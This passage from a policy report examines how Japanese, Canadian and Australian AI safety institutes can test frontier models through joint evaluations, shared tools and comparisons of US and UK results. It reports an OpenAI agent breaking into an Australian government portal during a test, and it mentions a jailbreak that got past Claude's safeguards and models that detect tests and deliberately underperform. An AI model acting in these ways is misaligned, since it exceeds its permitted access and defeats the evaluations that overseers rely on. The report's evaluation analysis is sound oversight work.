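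The first promise could help a new institute learn what Anthropic had found without repeating the work, but Anthropic would choose which findings to share. The joint evaluations could do more for the institute's independence, depending on who writes the tests and whether the institute gets the model before customers do.

Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney. The centre does not say which organisations then received it. The timing is consistent with Australia gaining access in the June expansion that brought the model to Japan. Australia's institute was not yet open when Anthropic announced the model in April, so it could not have tested the model then.

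The centre thinks Australia would waste its money trying to build a frontier model and should instead press Washington to give trusted allies priority. It also proposes that independent experts evaluate a model when officials fear its safeguards are weak, with help from Australia's institute and its counterparts. In June, though, the American export ban would have denied those experts access to the model they were meant to evaluate.

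On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers welfare and health payments. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), the agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal OpenAI test, and OpenAI took three months to disclose the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached public and non-public files in the Medicare Statistics Portal. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company's response. *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) called the incident apparently the first of its kind. On 2 October OpenAI revealed that it had found another hack of an Australian government agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*,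 2026).

Australia's institute had been open for 16 days when the first breach happened. Even a mature institute might not have prevented it, because the agent was running inside OpenAI, and a test shortly before public release could have come too late. The Australian government needed prompt notice and a copy of the agent's records. The EU can demand such information from developers and fine those that refuse, but Australia's institute has no such power.

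Australia could get some of this by agreement. A memorandum could commit a developer to tell the institute within, say, 72 hours if one of the developer's models had entered an Australian system without permission, and to hand over the relevant logs. A company might accept this more readily than a right to test unreleased models, since it would be sharing evidence about an attack on Australia. The institute could then form its own view of what went wrong, even if it never had access to the model.

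### What each strategy costs

These three countries have four main ways of working without early access. They can combine them, and to some extent they already do.

| Strategy | Closest example | Main cost | Levels of divergence it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models after release | Available to all three | Late warnings; no access to restricted models | All four, but only for the public version |
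| Specialise in local languages and uses | Japan | Little to say about hacking or weapons | All four, within the speciality |
| Fund outside research | Canada | Slow, and hard to direct at an urgent question | Interpretation and publication; measurement of public models |
| Rely on British or American results | A likely early course for Australia | No figures of its own | Interpretation and action; publication if the source allows it |

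An institute that tests a model after release can act as an ordinary customer. It needs no special agreement with confidentiality terms, so it can usually publish when it likes. It can also repeat an earlier UK AISI test to see whether the version on sale behaves the same way. But a company can close the account of a customer who keeps trying to break its safeguards, and any warning comes after the public is exposed. If Heron goes on sale on 1 March and a test takes four weeks, attackers will have had it for about a month before the institute reports anything.

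The more serious limitation is that the public version of a model may not be the one an institute most needs to test. An institute that bought access to Fable 5, for example, would have learned little about what Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, could do.

Open-weight models avoid this difficulty. An institute with enough computing power can download one, remove its safeguards, retrain it and publish the results, and no company or government can take the copy away. By UK AISI's measure, two recent open models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so an institute in Tokyo or Canberra could study roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier. That is too late to stop a release but early enough to help hospitals prepare for attackers who prefer free models. The lag could grow if Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models, stopped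 publishing them.

Specialising costs less and produces findings that nobody else has. Besides language, an institute could test how a model handles local medical guidelines, benefit rules or the software in its electricity grid. The results would carry particular weight with its own government, which has to decide whether to use the model for those purposes. But partners may come to see the institute as a supplier of translations. An institute that writes Japanese questions for an American test has what Adan and colleagues call content authority, but the Americans still decide what counts as harm and how to score the answers. To reach its own conclusions, a Japanese institute would have to control the scoring too.

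Funding academics protects publication better than the other strategies. A minister can bury a report by civil servants more easily than a paper by professors at three universities, and researchers who rely on government funding can still have secure jobs. However, an academic grant often takes a year or more to produce results, by which time the model studied may be obsolete. Academics also tend to study what interests them and what they can publish, so they are unlikely to keep running routine tests on new models. A government that relied entirely on grants could have excellent AI research but no staff available for urgent work, such as reading OpenAI's protocols after a shooting.

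Using British or American results takes the fewest resources and is a sensible way for a new institute to start. Australia's institute could accept a British figure and still judge the danger, or the right response to it, differently. It would have fewer American results to use, since US CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations by November 2026. An institute that relies on Britain could also lose both sources at once. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September, any ally waiting for the British results lost them too, though it had no part in the dispute.

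A small testing team would make such reliance safer. Suppose UK AISI reports that Heron completed 55 of 100 hacking tasks, and shares the tasks and its tools. After the release, two Australian testers could rerun 20 of the tasks, chosen at random, and expect about 11 successes. Chance alone would produce 4 or fewer less than 1% of the time, so if they got only 4, they would have good reason to ask whether the developer had changed the model or added safeguards, or whether one of the two teams had made a mistake.

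## Running joint tests: who designs, who runs and who interprets

Joint tests let an institute draw on its partners' staff, languages and computers, which matters most to small institutes such as Japan's and Canada's. The risk is that an institute puts its name to a test that others designed, ran and interpreted. That risk depends on who did each job, and the published joint tests give enough detail to work this out fairly well.

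### The American and British tests of late 2024

UK AISI and US AISI (as US CAISI was then called) began by passing test results along. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quoted Anthropic's statement that the British institute had tested a near-final version of that model before its release in June 2024 and had shared the results with the American one. When Anthropic upgraded the model in October, both institutes tested it and published their findings together (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In December they did the same for OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

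The US and UK AI safety institutes' first joint tests were only partly joint. *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (MLex, 2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" of Claude. Each institute chose and ran its own tasks, but the two discussed their methods and what the results meant, and gave the developer their findings before the model's release.

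The figures in brackets are the scores of the best other model that the same institute tested.

| Model and subject | US CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hacking | 40 public challenges: 32.5% (35%) | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: 90% at the easiest level (82%), 36% at the next (29%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software | Nine machine-learning tasks: 57% (48%) | Software engineering: 66% (64%) |
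| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biology | Slightly better than human experts at questions on DNA and protein sequences | No results published |
| o1, hacking | The same 40 challenges: 45% (35%) | The same collection: 79% at the easiest level (90%) |
| o1, software | The same nine tasks: 48% (49%) | Software engineering: 50% (67%) |
| o1, biology | Close to human experts at the same kind of question | No results published |

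Both institutes counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI sorted its challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them, from a technical person who knows little about cybersecurity to an apprentice with one to three years' experience. The American institute's software score runs from 0% for leaving a program unchanged to 100% for matching the best human improvement.

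The o1 results show how much the choice of tasks matters. On the American challenges, o1 was the best hacker of the five models tested. It solved everything that any of the others solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could solve. On the British challenges, it did no better than Claude. A minister who read only the American half would have thought that OpenAI had made a notable advance in hacking, an impression the British half would not have given.

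Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. When US CAISI reran Claude on the same 40 challenges for the o1 report, it solved 14 instead of 13. UK AISI's figure for Claude at apprentice level rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13, a difference of one solved task. UK AISI's apprentice score for o1 is also uncertain, because it is 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

The institutes came closest to repeating each other's work when they tested Claude's safeguards. UK AISI had earlier written a prompt that got around the safeguards of the older Claude, and US CAISI tried it on the new one. Both used harmful requests from the same three categories of HarmBench, a public collection. UK AISI counted how often Claude complied, which was 78% of the time on a single try and 98% within five tries. US CAISI graded how helpful the answers were on a scale of 1 to 5, and at least half scored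 4 or more under each of its four attacks. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest the safeguards were weak.

Even here the Americans depended on Anthropic for part of the measurement, because their automated grader was an unreleased version of the same Claude model, one that would not refuse to read harmful material. An earlier grader had given top marks to answers that staff found unhelpful, so they adjusted it until it matched their judgement better. On 50 answers that staff had marked by hand, the final grader matched their scores exactly on 32 and came within one point on 47. Staff had tuned it on those 50 answers, so it probably did somewhat worse on new ones.

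The institutes gave no verdict on safety in either joint report. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was "safe or appropriate for release", and noted that countries, including their own, differ on what counts as a harmful request. Britain's Home Office helped UK AISI write a private set of requests for help with crimes, and specialists from the US National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts for US CAISI. Britain kept control of its tasks and its interpretation of the results while taking part in a joint test.

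### The Network's three exercises

The Network's exercises involved more institutes and divided the work more clearly among them. For the pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used school mathematics problems, a reading comprehension test and a general knowledge test in fourteen languages. NIST, US CAISI's parent body, conceded that some of these tests were probably "saturated", meaning that good models all score too highly to be told apart. The members mainly wanted to learn how to run a test together. The American institute ran the multilingual test and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

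The second exercise, dated February 2025, had one strand on languages and another on hacking. According to Adan and colleagues, Singapore's institute gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. An automated scorer marked the answers and human annotators checked them. The models sometimes added a disclaimer and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In Kiswahili, results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

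The third, dated July 2025, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. One strand covered whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and the other covered hacking. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and Singapore then ran them.

Automated scoring was a weak point in both later exercises. In the second, the automated scorer disagreed with the human annotators more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and most often in Japanese, where they disagreed on 18.9% of answers. In the third, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on which model did the scoring, and was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

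| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Co-led and ran models | Led the hacking strand and ran models | Led the hacking strand and ran models |
| Japan | Not named | Co-led the language strand, translated the prompts and ran its own tests | Translated and analysed; no recorded runs |
| Canada | Not named | Cantonese and Farsi translation and analysis; no recorded runs | Farsi translation and analysis; no recorded runs |
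| Australia | Not named | Ran its own tests in Mandarin | Ran hacking tests and added measures |
| EU AI Office | Not named | Commented on the analysis; no recorded runs | Ran hacking tests and analysed the records |
| US CAISI | Co-led and ran models | Commented on the hacking analysis; no recorded runs | Absent |
| Singapore | Co-led and ran models | Led the language strand and ran all its main tests | Led the strand on leaks and fraud and ran its tests |

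These roles come from 29 records that Adan and colleagues compiled, one for each institute in each exercise. For each record, they asked who designed the test, whether the institute ran a model, and whether it had direct access or worked on output someone else had produced. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models too, and they built the tools for analysing the results.

Below the leaders, the allied institutes' roles varied considerably. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, although it led neither. Japan helped to lead the second exercise but has no recorded model runs in the third. The EU AI Office went from commenting to running hacking tests, but it contributed no recorded tasks or measures and so had little say over what the evaluation measured.

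More countries took part in interpreting the results. Japan, France, South Korea and Kenya analysed those in Japanese, French, Korean and Kiswahili, and Canada analysed those in Cantonese and Farsi, so each could report problems that Singapore's staff might have missed. But they all used the same list of harms and followed annotation guides that Singapore had written. A Canadian analyst could say that an answer in Farsi was more dangerous than its automated score suggested, but couldn't easily add a kind of harm that the exercise had left out.

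On this evidence, the main risk in the Network was not that members would accept American conclusions. The United States helped lead only the pilot and had dropped out by July 2025, so an institute that adopted the later results without checking them would mostly have been relying on Singapore and Britain. The first two exercises used open-weight models, which no government could withdraw halfway through. They were good practice for working together, but a poor guide to how members would divide the work on an unreleased American model.

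Only 22 of the 29 records contain a role, because the other seven concern members that took part in the pilot but are not named in the report on it. Adan and colleagues rate their evidence on the EU and the United States in the second exercise as low. They worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work and may omit model runs that took place. Canada's institute lists joint testing with foreign counterparts among its government-directed projects on its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, and translation and analysis would fit that description.

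### Inspect and the common guidance

Institutes that want to run tests themselves no longer have to build all the software. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, published in 2024, announced that the institute had made Inspect, its platform for running evaluations, open source. Singapore's institute has a comparable tool called Moonshot.

Inspect handles the routine parts of a test. In a hacking challenge, the software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, the software runs it inside a sealed-off computer and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This continues until the model finds the answer or runs out of turns. The software then scores the attempt and keeps a log. US CAISI adapted its hacking and machine-learning tasks to Inspect for the 2024 tests. In the hacking challenges, it allowed each model 100 messages and stopped any command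 that ran for more than 180 seconds.

An institute that has downloaded Inspect can keep using it without Britain's permission and replace any part it dislikes. This makes Inspect much safer to depend on than access to a model. Britain's influence is subtler, because a busy team may keep the settings and tools that come with Inspect, and those partly determine how capable a model appears.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has also begun to agree on methods. UK AISI became the Network's coordinator for 2026, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports agreement that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. The members met in Seoul that July and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which is for outside evaluators and covers tests that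 software can score.

Much of the advice is about avoiding self-deception. Evaluators should try out prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because otherwise they may tune the test until the model scores better than it should. As a starting point, the Network suggests using two to five questions for early exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. Evaluators should also keep full logs and check automated marks against human ones.

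The Network says evaluators who compare models should always grade answers with the same criteria and the same grader. They may vary the prompts and settings used to obtain those answers if they want to measure each model's best performance, since a prompt that works well for Claude may work poorly for GPT.

The document leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as the priority for the next round. For now, the members have agreed mostly on how to run the simpler tests, and the guidance largely omits tests of the hacking abilities that worry governments most. Because it also omits interpretation, an ally can follow every recommendation and still disagree with Washington about what a score implies.

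The United States has more influence on these methods than its attendance record suggests. The Network based its guidance on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, and refers readers to it for much of the detail. It also recommends a paper on how to read logs that UK AISI wrote with US CAISI. Following good American advice on measurement does not threaten an ally's independence, but an error in that advice could spread to every member.

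### What the institutes share with one another

Tools and methods are the easiest to share. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes sorting information by whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak would help somebody build more capable systems or misuse existing ones.

She would have the British and American institutes by default share with the whole Network their evaluation standards, software such as Inspect, and lessons about running an institute. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, and whether to share pre-release test results after the model is out. They would normally withhold pre-release results from the Network until the model was public, along with access to the model and its parameters, though they might still share these with particular allies.

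Her reasoning makes sense for the British and American institutes. Neither could compel companies to cooperate, and a leak might make a developer less willing to hand over its next model. But following it would leave Canada or Japan with good testing instructions and no warning about a model that was about to be released. They would have to negotiate separately for early results. UK AISI has agreements to work with both the American and Canadian institutes, and the Canadian one provides for shared expertise and secondments, but neither is known to guarantee early results.

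In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* set out a somewhat more open approach. The institute wants evaluators to publish their methods, the exact version of the model, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It says they should not publish instructions for attacking safeguards, but could send them securely to the developer or to government bodies such as the Network's members. It also wants evaluators to withhold a large share of their test questions so that developers cannot train on them.

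That last recommendation makes joint testing harder. If Canada keeps its questions secret even from Britain, Britain can't check whether they are any good, but giving them to nine partners makes a leak more likely. Canada could compromise by sharing a sample of the questions and explaining how it wrote and checked the others.

Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture". Institutes that avoid all duplication may never discover that a shared method is wrong, so some should repeat work that others have done.

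### How much five matching results are worth

A small fault in a testing tool can noticeably change a result. During the Claude test, UK AISI found that changes to its testing system were making one of the model's tools time out, and that the institute had stored information the model needed in the wrong place. Correcting these faults raised the scores. If five institutes had used the same faulty setup, all five would have underestimated Claude, and their agreement would have made the mistake harder to notice.

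Suppose the five allied institutes each estimate how often Heron, the invented American model, succeeds at hacking, and each estimate is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so their average will typically be wrong by only about 4.5 points. Errors with a common cause don't cancel in this way.

Let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of any two institutes. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. For *n* institutes with errors of similar size, the effective number of independent tests is

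*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each result has variance *s*², the average of *n* correlated results has variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* unrelated results has variance *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number.

| Correlation *r* | Effective number of tests from five institutes | Typical error of their average |
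|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 points |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 7.7 points |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.2 points |

At a correlation of 0.8, then, four extra institutes add hardly anything to the first. Recruiting more would not help much either, because the effective number of tests cannot exceed 1/*r*, or 1.25 here. Two institutes with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 1.7 tests, more than five at 0.8.

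There seems to be no published estimate of *r* for real institutes, and it surely varies between kinds of test. The Network's third exercise gives some reason to worry about scoring in particular. Disagreement with human annotators varied by 26 percentage points depending on which model did the grading, so a poor choice of grader could distort the results of every institute that used it.

Institutes could lower *r* by writing some of their own tasks and keeping them private. They could also use different software to run the model, have another grader mark the same answers, and ask native speakers to check a sample in each language. They could record a plan and a first set of results before talking to partners, since teams that meet every week, as they did in the pilot, may lead one another into the same mistake. Most of these steps have partial precedents. Japan and Australia ran their own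 tests alongside Singapore's in the second exercise, France tried a different scoring prompt in the third, and US CAISI and UK AISI have tested the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro separately.

But different tests are harder to compare. If Britain measures a success rate of 55% with its own tasks and tools, and Australia measures 30% with others, nobody can tell at first whether the tasks, the tools or the staff caused the gap. It would help if all five institutes ran the same 20 tasks with Inspect, and then each ran 40 of its own with whatever software it preferred. Different results on the common tasks would suggest a fault in an institute's setup or different versions of Heron. If the institutes agreed on the common tasks but differed on the rest, they should look first at their own tasks and software.

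Using a variety of tests also doesn't make up for a lack of competence. Suppose Britain's estimate is typically wrong by 10 points and a new institute's by 30, with unrelated errors. A plain average of the two would typically be wrong by about 16 points, more than the British estimate alone. The best weighting would count the British estimate nine times as heavily and reduce the typical error only to 9.5 points. A new institute would probably do better to copy Britain's tools at first and replace them as its staff gain experience than to insist on its own from the start.

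Some errors come from the developer, so they would remain however much the institutes varied their methods. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so both institutes had to adapt their software to it, and both warned that a better version might score higher. A model that detects tests and deliberately underperforms could likewise distort every team's results. Institutes can catch some of these errors by repeating part of the test on the public version.

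## Comparing US and British results on the same model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The model is convenient for comparing American and British judgements because it is open-weight, so both institutes could test it without asking permission. US CAISI reported on 1 May that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI reported in July that leading open-weight models, including V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind in hacking skills.

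### How each institute tested the model

US CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

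*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. US CAISI estimated all abilities and difficulties together, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave each of the five subjects equal weight. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

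UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking. The institute used 70 short tasks. A technical person with little security experience could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest call for more than ten years' experience. The institute also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

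| | US CAISI, May 2026 | UK AISI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Five, including hacking | Hacking only |
| Closest match for V4 Pro | GPT-5 | Opus 4.5 on short tasks; below Sonnet 4.5 on the network |
| Scoring | One ability score | Average success rate; average steps completed |
| Limits on hacking tasks | 1 million weighted tokens | 2.5 million tokens and five attempts per short task; 100 million tokens and ten runs on the network |
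| Uncertainty | 800 ± 28 points (95% interval) | Best and worst runs on the network; no margin for the lag |
| Trend | A lead of roughly eight months | Down from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. US CAISI's count gives most weight to the tokens the model writes, so the two token limits are not directly comparable.

### How a score becomes a lag

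To calculate a lag, testers find the date when the frontier first reached the tested model's score and count the months from that date to the model's release. If the frontier rises steadily by *g* points a month and is *d* points above the model on its release day, the lag is *d*/*g* months.

Two institutes can test the same model on the same day, make no mistakes, and still disagree about how far it is behind the frontier. Suppose the frontier gains 50 points a month and stands at 1,000 when a hypothetical open-weight model called Plover comes out. One institute tests five subjects and gives Plover 600 points, which puts it 400 points, or eight months, behind. The other tests only hacking, Plover's strongest subject, and gives it 750, which puts it 250 points, or five months, behind.

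The invented rate is close to the real one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. GPT-5.5 came out roughly eight months after GPT-5 and scored 460 points more than V4 Pro, a gain of about 57 points a month. US CAISI's margin of 28 points therefore equals only half a month. But this margin covers only chance variation on the tasks US CAISI chose, not the effect of choosing other tasks, which was three months in Plover's case.

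The gap between real models can also shift this much from one benchmark to another. KrASIA reported the scores that the Chinese developer Z.ai gave for its model GLM-5.3. On a benchmark for finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 got 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 got 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 got 54.4% and Mythos 5 got 78.0%. Someone who used only the first benchmark would conclude that GLM-5.3 did not lag behind Mythos 5.

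The lag also depends on how fast the frontier is improving. If the best closed models gained 100 points a month in hacking, Plover's 250-point gap would be a lag of two and a half months. A short lag can therefore reflect fast progress by those models rather than a small gap in capability. This may be true in hacking, where UK AISI found that the length of task a frontier model can complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling time had shortened.

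The frontier also jumps with each release, so testers have to decide which earlier model counts as a match. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, read UK AISI's chart as placing V4 Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Opus 4.5, from November. The lag is five months counting from Opus 4.5 and eight counting from GPT-5. On that reading, the whole difference between the two institutes' figures for V4 Pro could come from which of these models they counted from.

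A lag also measures how long ago frontier models performed at the same level, not how far ahead they are now. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was about seven months behind on The Last Ones, where it stalled around step 11 of 32. By then, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were completing nearly the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). A company defending its network would care more about that difference in steps than about the lag in months.

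### Whether the findings conflict

The best evidence comes from GLM-5.2, because both institutes published a separate result for its hacking ability. CAISI, the American centre, fitted one set of ability scores for all subjects and another for hacking alone (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

| Model and test | Closest earlier model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, US CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | 8 |
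| V4 Pro, UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| V4 Pro, UK AISI, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 |
| GLM-5.2, US CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, US CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

Both institutes matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. The match is loose, since GLM-5.2 solved 39% of US CAISI's hacking challenges and Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in the spring, a difference that could be due to chance. The agreement is also somewhat weaker evidence because both institutes use UK AISI's testing software. Even so, the May and July headlines seem to differ mainly because one covers five subjects and the other covers hacking.

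UK AISI's range of four to seven months also fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was behind the hacking frontier even when new. So the frontier must have passed V4 Pro's level at least seven months before V4 Pro came out, which is close to the American figure. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

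A smaller disagreement may remain over V4 Pro's hacking ability. US CAISI gave it 32% on 285 hacking challenges, the same as the small American model GPT-5.4 mini and well below Opus 4.6's 46%. US CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the rest statistically, and it did not calculate a lag from these scores. UK AISI considered V4 Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which US CAISI did not include in its table. If US CAISI published a score for Opus 4.5 on the same challenges, readers could see whether the two institutes disagree.

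Different limits on computing could also explain part of the gap. UK AISI found in separate work that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured ability and how fast the frontier appears to advance. In its open-weight study, UK AISI reran the short tasks with 50 million tokens each and the matching models stayed the same, so its result seems fairly robust. US CAISI has not reported a similar check for V4 Pro.

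The trends are harder to reconcile. US CAISI wrote in May that the American frontier tended to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. UK AISI reported a narrowing gap, but its 2025 figures come from internal tests that outsiders can't examine, and the old and new ranges overlap. US CAISI's figure for all subjects fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. That drop is consistent with a narrowing gap, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

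UK AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3, which came out about four months after Mythos Preview. That is close to the 57.2% that US CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and US CAISI ran their own versions of the test, but it suggests that on this benchmark the gap between open models and the leading ones had not widened again.

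### Private benchmarks and prices

Some online commenters dismissed the American study of V4 Pro as the US government finding that American models win on tests only the government can run. The scores partly support this complaint. On the six public benchmarks in software, science and mathematics, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four and was no more than five points behind on the other two. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the three remaining benchmarks, two of which were not public.

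US CAISI does not appear to have answered these critics directly, but it had taken several precautions. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. It also used private tests to keep DeepSeek from training on the questions. DeepSeek had used benchmarks it chose itself to put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old.

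The critics were also partly wrong about which tests were secret. US CAISI's July report describes its hacking challenges as public, and a private foundation, not the government, made the abstract reasoning test. Only PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, belongs to US CAISI and is closed to outsiders. Much the same complaint applies to UK AISI, which kept most of its hacking challenges private when it tested Claude in 2024. UK AISI could check the American result by running US CAISI's public challenges on V4 Pro.

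The two institutes gave very different impressions of V4 Pro's price. US CAISI excluded American models that cost significantly more per token than V4 Pro or did significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

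The American rule for choosing a comparison can be criticized for excluding the expensive models that would have made V4 Pro look cheap. But a business that wants the cheapest adequate model would make the same choice, and GPT-5.4 mini had a similar ability score. The British comparison instead measures how much less it costs to get last November's frontier hacking ability from an open model.

DeepSeek had probably also cut its prices between the two studies. US CAISI listed its lowest price, for text the model had already processed, as $0.0145 per million tokens. Even at that price, a full network run of 100 million tokens would cost $1.45, but UK AISI estimated $1.19.

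Judging by its findings on cost, US CAISI does not always favour American companies. When CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST announced that they lagged behind American ones in cost as well as performance, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, declared that "American AI dominates". In 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than other models of similar ability.

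### A shared finding on Kimi K3

The institutes published a single assessment of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on 23 July 2026, a week after its release. American officials had a stake in the result. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), they had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Kimi K3 had just beaten the best American models in a website coding comparison.

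The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model's hacking ability "significantly below" that of the newest frontier models. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking control of a target, using 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder gives 76% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which the best models did for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

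The institutes called these results preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's parameters, and the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. Their overall hacking score for the model came from ExploitBench alone and had a wider margin of error than other models' scores.

In the joint reports of 2024, each institute presented its own results. The Kimi K3 assessment attributes everything to both institutes, so readers can't tell whether one of them thought the model was closer to the frontier than the other did. It also gives no lag in months, the figure on which their earlier headlines had differed. Leaving it out was technically justified, because a lag based on one benchmark would have been unreliable. But a joint text gives each institute fewer chances to show where its own judgement differs.

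### Open weights as a route to independence

An institute that runs an open-weight model on machines it controls has design authority and most of the infrastructure authority it needs. US CAISI downloaded Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the developers could not watch the tests. UK AISI did not use the developers' services either. An institute may still have to rent computing power, but it can change suppliers and repeat the test later on exactly the same model.

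An estimate of how far an open model lags behind American models is less independent than the rest of such a study, because testers need American models for comparison. US CAISI measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, which is access ordinary customers do not get. Suppose Canada's institute tested an open model against the public version of Heron, the invented American model used throughout this report. Heron's refusals would lower its score, making the open model's lag look shorter than it is.

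Japan's institute avoided this problem by comparing two open models, which needs no American permission. It published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. In April, Japan's Cabinet Office had written that the institute could not evaluate models itself, so this was considerable progress in six months.

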